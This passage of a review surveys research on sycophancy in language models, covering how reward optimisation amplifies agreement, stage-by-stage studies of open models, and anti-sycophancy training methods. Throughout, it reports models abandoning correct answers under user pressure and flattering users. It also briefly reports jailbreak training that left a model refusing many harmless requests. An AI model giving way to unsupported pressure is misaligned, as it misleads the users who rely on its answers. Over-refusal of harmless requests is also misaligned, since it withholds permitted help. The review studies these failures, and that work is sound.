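If the first answer was 1 and the concession changes it to 3, the annotators who check will choose the concession too. It then wins 85 per cent of the comparisons, and its lead grows to about 1.73. The reward model has learned something about correctness, since it gives a justified concession a larger lead than an unjustified one. But the lead is positive in both cases, so the language model gets a higher reward by conceding, whether its first answer was right or wrong.

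Because of that lead, reinforcement learning makes the model concede more often. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is 1/β times the KL divergence, a larger β lets training change the model more to raise the reward. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the odds of conceding by e^(β × lead). The table shows the result for a model that concedes 30 per cent of the time before training.

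| Optimisation pressure (β) | Break rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 71% |
| 5 | 76% | over 99% |
| 10 | 96% | over 99% |

Light training makes this model more selective about when it concedes, because a justified concession gains more reward over holding firm than an unjustified one does. Heavier training makes it concede almost every time, although only three in five annotators preferred the unjustified concession. Blindly changing answers raises the expected reward under this reward model however accurate the first answers are, whereas under an answer checker it does so only when few of them are right.

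GRPO can even discard the size of a concession's lead in score, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the scores in a group differ only because some answers concede, a concession gets the same advantage whether its lead is 0.41 or 4.1.

The numbers in this example are invented, but in 2023 Sharma and colleagues found this kind of preference in the human comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. People and preference models also sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one. All five assistants the researchers tested behaved sycophantically across four kinds of task.

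One of Sharma and colleagues' tests used the same challenge as the example, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" According to Yao and colleagues, studies using this kind of challenge have found that chat models drop a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of questions, depending on the model and the wording. Because Sharma and colleagues tested finished assistants, their results show that the behaviour and the preference for it coexist, but not how much of the behaviour the preference caused.

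### When optimisation increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy, which it defines as agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys. The paper treats RLHF in two stages, first learning a reward from comparisons and then optimising the model against that reward.

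The second stage is easier to analyse on its own, with the reward held fixed. Let a be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user, and let M be the average of e^(β × reward) over a set of replies. Training changes the share of agreeing replies by

a × (1 − a) × (M for agreeing replies − M for correcting replies) / (M for all replies).

Agreement therefore increases exactly when M is larger for the agreeing replies than for the others. In the example above, with β = 1 and a correct first answer, M is 1.5 times as large for the agreeing replies, and the formula gives the rise in agreement from 30 to 39 per cent.

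When β is small, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, but a larger β gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, which can reverse the effect of training. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, while a tenth of the corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. Corrections average 0.3, so at β = 0.5 training increases agreement. At β = 2, the high-scoring corrections get enough weight that training reduces agreement. A few very high-scoring flattering replies could instead increase it.

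If the starting model almost never agrees with false claims, the factor a × (1 − a) is close to zero, so weak optimisation barely increases that agreement. Strong optimisation can still increase it a lot. If the model in the example conceded only 1 per cent of its right answers before training, it would concede 1.5 per cent at β = 1 but 37 per cent at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected is therefore true under weak optimisation but not in general.

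The same reasoning applies to best-of-N selection, which leaves the model unchanged. A program samples N replies, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. As N grows, the returned reply tends to score higher, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies are over-represented among the highest scores.

In the first stage, Shapira and colleagues trace any difference in reward between agreeing and correcting replies to its only possible source, comparisons that pair one with the other. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward, so its sign determines whether weak optimisation makes agreement more or less common.

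The average log-odds can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. Agreement wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, because the near-unanimous rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference in the other nine. The reward difference can also have the opposite sign to the average if the formula describes people's choices badly. The paper proves only that a strong enough preference outweighs this error.

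Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons annotators might prefer a reply that agrees with a false claim. A supportive reply may feel kinder, even to an annotator who doesn't share the user's belief, or the annotator may share the misconception. Because of the second possibility, the researchers conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but they do not test this. In either case, annotators prefer replies that match whatever the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides of a question can still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

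### A penalty for the increase

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model does, they find the one closest to the ordinary result of training, as measured by KL divergence. A developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing reply. For a given prompt, the penalty is

(1/β) × ln(M for agreeing replies / M for correcting replies),

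or zero if this is negative. For the concession that replaces 3 with 1, the penalty comes to 0.41 at every β, which cancels the lead exactly. The trained model then concedes 30 per cent of its right answers, as it did before.

So the penalty prevents training from making the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. A developer would also need a reliable detector of agreement, and the researchers warn that a model optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so the developer also needs a way to identify those prompts during training. A checker can do this for questions with a stored solution, but disputed advice has no such solution, which is why the developer needed a reward model in the first place.

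The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this correction is the smallest that works, but it does not train a model with it. It cites Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### What public reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user disputed the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. The researchers sampled 128 replies to each prompt, half with the model instructed to support the user and half with it instructed to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

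The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" prompts and about the same for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. The reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, which suggests that rewarding agreement is a widespread fault but not a general rule.

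Replies written under instructions to support the user may also sound warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored that style. Their list of prompts also includes a version in which the user suggests the correct answer, so some of the measured preference may be for agreeing with a user who was right.

The next experiment tested whether the sign of the difference predicts the effect of optimisation. The researchers divided the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained only by imitation. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This is good support for the selection part of the theory, because neither the sorting nor the scores depended on that model's own replies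 to instructions. A version of the same Llama model after reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the imitation-trained version. That fits the theory too, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and does not separate the preference for agreement from everything else that reinforcement learning changed.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If preferences were the main source of sycophancy, it should be rare before preference training and common afterwards. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model is trained only to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good replies to instructions. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method,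 which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then go through reinforcement learning with an answer checker, while the final SmolLM3 was made by merging two earlier copies.

The table shows the results on three benchmarks, in per cent. SycEval measures how often the model changes a right answer to a wrong one after an objection. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with the user's stated views, and 50 per cent is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users or accepting their framing when they ask for advice.

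| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
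| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every comparison, the fine-tuned model's score before that stage was at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. Preference training was therefore not the main source of the behaviour in these models.

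The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning with an answer checker, a stage that involved no preferences. It raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points and its SycEval score by 4.1. The same stage barely affected Tülu 3, so the effect is not general, but the OLMo 3 result resembles Abbasloo and Cheng's finding that a model trained only for accuracy became more likely to give up right answers.

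Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activations when its answers agreed with the user and when they did not, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how strongly training samples activated this direction. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about equally on two of the three families, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family also came from fine-tuning.

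This part of the study is less convincing. The highest-scoring examples often described named people and contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly reflect warmth. Adding the direction to the activations of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 made their replies clearly more sycophantic, but had almost no effect on OLMo 3's. The number of examples is also a poor measure of their influence, because preference training depends on the contrast between two replies. The preferred replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three families, which agrees with Sharma and colleagues.

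### Why a change rate can mislead

Oddly, the base models in the SycEval rows gave up more right answers than any later version, though nobody had trained them to please users. The prompts may be part of the reason. After an objection to the first answer, the prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer should change, whereas the later versions received an ordinary chat message.

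Yao and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a change rate mixes a suggestion's influence with the model's firmness. They measure firmness as the lead, in log-odds, of the model's answer over the suggested one, and define the push as the amount by which a suggestion reduces that lead.

Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a chat model a lead of 5, so that on a two-option question they are 73 and 99 per cent confident. A user's suggestion pushes the base model by 1.5 and the chat model by 3. Only the base model switches, because the push exceeds its lead. The chat model looks more resistant, although the suggestion moved it twice as far. Its larger lead would also stop it from switching if its answer were wrong and the user were right.

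The researchers measured both quantities in 13 versions of models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Training after the base stage made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the sets and by up to 17 points on the fourth. The pattern was the same in larger models, and answers from a Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters were less firm than those from the chat version with 8 billion.

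Base models already responded to a suggestion when it came in the same message as the question. They also ranked sources in much the same order as the final models trained from them. In ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, the base and final models agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect came from mentioning an option rather than from deference to a source, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

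The result was different in conversation. The researchers let each model answer first, used only the questions it got right, and compared base and trained models on answers they held equally firmly. They excluded the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped giving readable answers in the second turn. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the other base models mostly kept their answers, abandoning no more than 20 per cent at any level of firmness except for Qwen2.5's least firm answers. The final models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest.

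An objection that named another answer was much more effective. The trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12 to 52 per cent of questions when it came with the question, but on 61 to 100 per cent when it came as a reply to their answer. For most of them, the firmness of the original answer then made little difference. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at each stage after the base. Qwen2.5's chat version was the exception, giving up nearly all its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. A model can therefore go through all this training and still be less likely to give up an answer it is more confident in when a user disagrees.

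### How far the two accounts conflict

Base models give way readily in one of the two stage-by-stage studies and hardly at all in the other. The type of objection explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' objections always named a wrong answer, and some added a claim of expertise, an invented justification or an invented citation. Half of the objections also came before the question instead of after an answer. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model from which Tülu 3 was trained. It gave up 59 per cent of its right answers in Yang and colleagues' test. In Yao and colleagues' test, it gave up about half when the user named an alternative, but no more than 20 per cent when the user did not, however firmly the user objected.

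Both studies also found that Tülu 3 gave way less in conversation after DPO than before it, while the OLMo models (OLMo 2 in one study and OLMo 3 in the other) gave way more after each stage that followed fine-tuning. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on the recipe. Shapira and colleagues' condition predicts this, because optimisation increases agreement where the reward favours it and reduces agreement where it does not.

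The formal result also depends on earlier training, because its factor a × (1 − a) is zero if the starting model never agrees with false claims. Pretraining and fine-tuning must therefore supply the agreeable replies that preference training makes more or less common. In the open models, those earlier stages account for most of the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues show that a reward can amplify it, but not that it usually begins with human preferences.

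The open models don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause of giving way, either. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models, which had gone through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data. The open models could therefore have learned a tendency to agree by imitating that text. All the models in the study are also small, and companies may give users' approval more weight in training than the open models' recipes do.

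OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that training on human preferences can make a model more sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The company blamed post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals, an explanation that Shapira and colleagues cite as consistent with their account. The episode was not a controlled experiment, but the change appeared between two versions of one product. Earlier training may have taught GPT-4o to flatter, but it does not readily explain why the updated version flattered so much more.

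## What training against sycophancy does to justified changes of answer

A developer can train a model not to give in to pushback by challenging its right answers during training and rewarding it for keeping them. This is the opposite of training on failures. If every first answer in the revision data is right, a model can earn the full reward by never changing its answer.

Suppose the model answers 3 to the remainder problem and the user says, "I think it's 1." The model keeps 3 and earns a point. It may have redone the division, or it may have learned to repeat whatever it said first. The difference appears only when the model starts with 1 and the user points out that 192 = 27 × 7 + 3. A model that follows the user's arithmetic changes its answer to 3, while one that has learned to repeat itself stays at 1. The table shows which training exchanges distinguish these two behaviors if the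 reward is for rejecting wrong suggestions and accepting right ones.

| Training exchange | Model that weighs the challenge | Model that never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answer, wrong or unsupported challenge | Keeps its answer, rewarded | Keeps its answer, rewarded |
| Wrong first answer, challenge that names another wrong answer | Rejects the suggestion, rewarded | Rejects the suggestion, rewarded |
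| Wrong first answer, sound correction | Changes, rewarded | Keeps its answer, not rewarded |

Only sound corrections distinguish resistance to pressure from stubbornness. How many does a training set need? Let m be their share of the exchanges, and let all the others be wrong challenges to right answers. A model that never changes earns 1 − m on average. A model that keeps its right answers with probability h and accepts sound corrections with probability u earns (1 − m)h + mu, which is more when

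m × u > (1 − m) × (1 − h).

With h = 0.9 and u = 0.8, one exchange in nine is enough. A model that is worse at telling the two kinds of challenge apart, with h = 0.7 and u = 0.6, needs one in three. A model that accepts every challenge earns m, so judging the challenges earns more only while m is below 0.82 for the first model and 0.64 for the second.

### Training on pressure, on evidence and on both

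In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind S2R, trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; PopQA, on obscure people and places; EX-FEVER, with claims to judge true or false; and AQuA, with algebra problems.

When the model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When its first answer was wrong, the model received a short note with accurate information supporting the right one, presented either as neutral reference material or as the user's own view, introduced by "I think". The researchers measured how often the model abandoned right answers under unsupported pressure (the break rate) and how often it corrected wrong ones when given good evidence (the fix rate).

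Before any training, when users pushed back without offering evidence, the two Llama models gave up more than 70 per cent of their right answers on average, Gemma 3 4B about half and Qwen3-8B 17 per cent. When a neutral note supplied evidence, the four models fixed between 54 and 64 per cent of their wrong answers. Presenting the same note as the user's opinion lowered each model's share by 7 to 15 percentage points. All four models, including those that gave in most readily, therefore discounted evidence when it came from a user.

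Ma and colleagues then applied direct preference optimization with three sets of preference pairs. One set taught a model to keep right answers under pressure, another taught it to accept evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions. The fix rate here is the one for neutral notes. Successful training would lower the break rate and raise the fix rate.

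| Test | Resist pressure: breaks | Resist pressure: fixes | Accept evidence: breaks | Accept evidence: fixes | Both: breaks | Both: fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

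The worst result is on EX-FEVER, where training to resist pressure prevented more justified changes than unjustified ones. The paper gives starting rates only for the questions that supplied the training data. If the test questions were similar, the break rate fell from about 91 to 58 per cent and the fix rate from about 80 to 26. By these estimates, the trained model was still more than twice as likely to abandon a right answer after an unsupported suggestion as to correct a wrong one after an accurate note. When the note was written in the user's voice, the fix rate fell by 48.9 points, to below 10 per cent.

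By the signal-detection formulas given earlier, most of this is due to a higher threshold for changing, which rose from about −1.1 to 0.2. Sensitivity, here the difference between the model's response to evidence and its response to pressure, was already negative and fell from about −0.5 to −0.8, so by this measure the training also made the model slightly worse at distinguishing evidence from pressure.

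On AQuA, the same training lowered Llama's acceptance of neutral notes by 18.3 points and of notes in the user's voice by 53.2 points. Llama seems to have learned to discount what users say, whether or not they support their claims. Training it to accept evidence raised its acceptance of neutral notes by 15.0 points but lowered its acceptance of notes in the user's voice by 3.0 points. It also made the model give way to pressure 11.7 points more often, which would bring its break rate close to 99 per cent.

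On PopQA, all three kinds of training reduced Llama's breaks and increased its fixes, so the trade-off is not inevitable. This may be partly because the notes often state the missing fact outright, as in "Magdeburg is the capital of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt". A model can more easily recognize such a note as useful than one it must combine with a claim to judge the claim true or false. But after training to resist pressure, Gemma accepted the user's notes on PopQA 15.7 points less often, so training can make a model accept less evidence even when that evidence is easy to use.

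### When joint training worked and when training failed

Across the 16 combinations of four models and four tests, training to resist pressure reduced breaks in 12. In nine of those 12, the model also accepted at least one form of the evidence less often. Training to accept evidence raised at least one fix rate in 13 combinations, but breaks became more common in seven of those 13.

Joint training improved all three measures (breaks, fixes from neutral notes and fixes from the user's notes) in nine of the 16 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, it reduced breaks by 46.9 points, raised fixes from neutral notes by 13.5 and raised fixes from the user's notes by 20.1, all larger gains than either kind of training produced alone. Both Llama models and Gemma improved on every measure on TruthfulQA and PopQA. But on AQuA, joint training increased Llama-3.1-8B's breaks by 11.1 points.

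These counts make the trade-off look somewhat more consistent than it is, because Ma and colleagues count any decline, however small. Gemma's joint training on EX-FEVER counts as a trade-off because acceptance of neutral notes fell by half a point, even though breaks fell by 15.4 points and acceptance of the user's notes rose by 4.9. The TruthfulQA test has only 120 questions, so a change of 3 points there is about two answers. The large losses on EX-FEVER are much harder to attribute to chance, since that test has 1,000 questions.

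Qwen3, which rarely gave way to pressure before training, did worst. Training to resist pressure made it give way more on all four tests, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, even though it received 1,006 training pairs, more than twice as many as any other model. Ma and colleagues class these results as failures instead of trade-offs because the training didn't make the model give way less, as intended. When they trained Qwen3 only to imitate the preferred replies from the same pairs, it gave way less on three of the four tests, so the failure seems to come at least partly from the preference method. Joint training improved all three measures for Qwen3 only on EX-FEVER, and by no more than 1.5 points.

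Joint training by imitation also improved all three measures in nine of 16 combinations across the four models, so it did not remove the trade-off in general. Evidence made up 70 to 81 per cent of the joint training pairs for the Llama models and Gemma but only 44 per cent for Qwen3, and these experiments can't show whether a different mix would have helped Qwen3.

Success in joint training also does not establish that a model has learned to judge evidence. In these experiments, pressure always followed a right answer and pushed towards a wrong one, while every note was accurate and followed a wrong answer. A model could do well by keeping its answer whenever it received "Are you sure?" and changing it whenever it received a paragraph of facts, without considering whether the facts were true. The notes in the user's voice make this harder, but a full test would also need inaccurate notes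 after right answers and unsupported suggestions that happen to be correct. Abbasloo and Cheng's counter-arguments came closer to such a test because right and wrong ones could take the same form. Their trained models still became more reluctant to accept right challenges, despite equal penalties for surrender and stubbornness.

### Instructions to agree less

A developer can also discourage sycophancy without training, by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests two such instructions. The milder one is to avoid being "overly agreeable" and to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. The firmer one is to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back.

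Both instructions mention only the user, but they also made models less likely to adopt an answer endorsed by an expert, a textbook or a tool that the prompt described as trustworthy. For half of the test questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source endorsed the right one, so some of the changes that the instructions discouraged would have been corrections.

Falls in adoption of the user's position correlated at 0.87 with falls in adoption of the source's position across four frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. The correlation was 0.90 for two much smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The open models' results also include activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations, as Dong and colleagues did. None of these mitigations changed the models' parameters, so neither correlation is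 evidence about training.

A high correlation shows that the instructions that most reduced the user's influence also tended to most reduce the source's, but it doesn't measure how much useful updating was lost. If one instruction reduced the user's influence by 40 points and the source's by 10, and another reduced them by 20 and 5, the correlation would be perfect, even though both instructions had preserved most of the response to the source.

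Further tests on the open models suggest that such instructions can help a model resist unsupported pushback while helping much less against arguments for wrong answers. With the milder instruction, Llama gave way to plain suggestions and doubts 21.8 per cent of the time, down from 57.4. When the user attached an argument to a wrong suggestion, the rate fell only from 89.7 to 79.2 per cent, and with the firmer instruction it was almost unchanged at 89.5. A model should give an argument more weight than a bare opinion, but Llama usually accepted these arguments even though they supported wrong answers.

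The milder instruction also lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent, though those questions contained no user's opinion. Some of the apparent harm to updating may therefore reflect a general decline in the model's ability to answer questions. Both instructions affected Qwen2.5 much less. Its rate of giving way to plain suggestions and doubts fell from 51.3 per cent to 48.3 with the milder instruction and 43.6 with the firmer one.

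### Training on rebuttals

Some training methods aim to make a model resist pressure while leaving it open to correction. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) make this claim for Pressure-Tune, which trains a model to imitate rebuttals written by a stronger model. Each training conversation begins with a science question and a correct answer. A simulated user then insists on a randomly chosen wrong option. The stronger model, which has the correct answer in its instructions, explains why the user's option is wrong and restates the original answer.

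The researchers built 11,190 of these conversations, and the right response in every one was to keep the first answer. No reward is involved, but the data have the same weakness as a reward for never changing an answer.

In the tests, the user responds to the model's answer, right or wrong, by naming a wrong option that the model did not choose. The table shows how often four of the models adopted the user's option on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

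| Model | Right answers, before | Right answers, after | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.1% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.1% | 31.8% | 100% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.2% | 2.2% | 95.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1% | 1.0% | 89.7% | 23.1% |

Pressure-Tune clearly makes models resist wrong suggestions. Accuracy on unchallenged questions changed by less than 1.5 points in seven of the eight models, so the resistance didn't come from general damage to the models. This kind of training can cause such damage. One version of pinpoint tuning, an earlier method, made Llama-3-8B slightly more resistant than Pressure-Tune did, but cut its accuracy on unchallenged questions from 79.3 to 34.0 per cent.

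Zhang and colleagues say that Pressure-Tune keeps a model responsive to valid feedback, but their experiments don't show this because no simulated user ever offers a valid correction. Their overall measure, the sycophancy resistance rate, is the share of wrong suggestions that a model does not adopt. A model that never changed an answer would score 100 per cent, even on questions it had got wrong.

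Still, the counts give a little indirect evidence that the models could change their answers after training. The trained Qwen3-4B adopted the user's option after 23 per cent of its wrong answers and only 1 per cent of its right ones. Training raised the odds ratio between the two from about 11 to 30, and from 2.6 to 12 for Qwen3-1.7B, so both models were still more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. But the wrong answers probably came from harder questions, on which a model changes any answer more readily, and every change from a wrong answer was to another wrong answer. It remains unknown whether a trained model would change to the right answer when given a good argument for it.

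### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Consistency training treats a user's opinion as irrelevant to the answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) give a model a plain question and record its reply. They then add a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to respond as it did without the remark. The model's own replies serve as the training targets, so the method needs neither an answer checker nor human preferences.

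Consistency training has two versions. Bias-augmented Consistency Training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, trains the model to reply to the prompt with the opinion in the same words it used for the plain prompt. Activation Consistency Training works on the model's internal activations before the reply begins. It minimizes the average squared distance between the model's activations on the prompt with the opinion and the original model's activations on the plain prompt, over the text shared at the end of both prompts.

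Both versions of the training made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of replies to MMLU questions that avoided the suggestion rose from 67.8 per cent to 79.5 when training matched the words and 80.1 when it matched the activations. Its accuracy on plain questions also rose slightly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 86.0 per cent to 89.2 and 86.7 respectively, with small losses of accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization on Gemini, the share fell from 86.0 to 73.0 per cent. Preference training also made Qwen3, which was already fairly resistant, less resistant in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.

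As with Pressure-Tune, the user's suggestion was wrong in training and testing, so we can't tell from the results whether the models would still accept a correct one. The method may also train a model to repeat its mistakes, because it includes questions the model gets wrong and uses the wrong reply as the target. This does no harm when the user is also wrong, but if the user had suggested the right answer, the same target would train the model to reject it.

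Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. Their work on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusal, shows how this could happen. Training Gemini to respond to disguised requests as it did to plain ones cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But the model then answered only 73.1 per cent of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 98.1. The researchers attribute part of this drop to how they chose among training runs, and expect adding examples of harmless requests to reduce it. For sycophancy, the corresponding examples would be conversations in which the user's correction is right.

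A developer could add such examples but could not get their targets from consistency alone, because when a message contains good evidence, the model should no longer give the reply it gave to the plain question. The developer would first have to decide which messages contain evidence and which contain only an opinion. The two-part test in *Pressure, What Pressure?* requires the same decision.

### How deployed models respond

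Tests of deployed models also tend to challenge correct answers. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London launched the report *Can we trust AI on climate information?* at the COP31 climate conference. Illingworth (2026) writes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the researchers disputed climate answers that 15 AI models had got right. All 15 gave up a significant share of these answers, most of them at the first objection. Illingworth adds that the report doesn't break down the results of this experiment by model.

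Illingworth ran a small test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with nine conversations each. He made three false claims about climate change and applied three kinds of pressure: simple disagreement, a false claim of expertise and invented evidence. None of the products changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, in four of them when he claimed to be a climate scientist. Nine conversations each are too few to rank the products reliably, and since every claim was false, a product that ignored all objections would have done as well as any.

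Difficulty probably explains some of the variation between such tests. When Zhang and colleagues challenged commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 2.9 per cent of cases on ARC-Challenge but 58.5 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions. The rate rose from 8.3 to 67.2 per cent for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.3 to 3.1 per cent for OpenAI's o3. A model that keeps its right answers about well-known facts may therefore still switch to wrong ones on specialist questions, where a user is less likely to notice the mistake.

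Newer models do respond to how strongly a prompt supports a claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, the four frontier models followed a wrong claim more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate in the past. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. However, the models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

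Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When a credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27 per cent for Opus 5 and 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's lower rate with users makes it look far less sycophantic, but it was also less willing to change its answer when a change would have been warranted.

If these figures cover comparable questions, Opus 5's odds of following the source were about 1.4 times its odds of following the user, while Sonnet 5's were about 14 times. Sonnet 5 gave way far too often, but it distinguished more sharply between a bare opinion and a better-supported claim. Opus 5 may have had some reason for caution, since the only evidence of the source's reliability was a statement in the prompt. The study can't show how each model's training produced this behaviour, and Opus 5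 may simply be less likely to change its answers.

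## Whether giving way and correcting errors are one tendency

Training against sycophancy can make a model correct fewer of its own errors. This may happen because the training data contains too few sound corrections, which a developer can fix by adding more. It may also happen because the model uses the same internal process to give way to pressure and to correct its mistakes. A reward aimed at either behaviour would then tend to change the other too, and better data might not be enough.

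Giving way and correcting errors can overlap a good deal and still be trained separately. Suppose that one direction of change in the parameters increases giving way the most, another increases correction the most, and equal steps along them have equal effects. Suppose also that the cosine between them is 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Training only against giving way might cut the break rate from 30 to 14 per cent, a fall of 1 in log-odds. It would also lower the log-odds of a fix by 0.6, which would take a fix rate of 50 per cent down to 35. A developer whose reward covers both behaviours can also move the parameters in other directions. To a first approximation, a step at right angles to the direction for giving way leaves that behaviour unchanged and still has 80 per cent of the greatest effect that a step of its size could have on correction. That effect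 shrinks to nothing only as the cosine approaches 1.

### Shared neurons and attention heads

Ma and colleagues, whose preference training often improved one behaviour at the expense of the other, looked for the cause inside the same four models. They examined neurons, which process each token separately, and attention heads, which carry information between tokens. For each question they took the log of the ratio between the probability of the right answer and that of a particular wrong one. They then gave every component the score

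(activation with the second message − activation without it) × gradient of the log-ratio with respect to that activation,

averaged over many questions. The product estimates how much of the message's effect passes through the component. As in their training experiments, the message was an unsupported suggestion after a right answer (for giving way) or an accurate note after a wrong one (for correction). The researchers ranked the components by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and compared the two lists.

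The lists overlapped heavily. On TruthfulQA, they shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons, depending on the model, and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads. Across all four question sets, the overlap was 38 to 90 per cent for the top 50 neurons and 26 to 80 per cent for the top 5,000. Two random selections of 5,000 neurons would share only 1 or 2 per cent.

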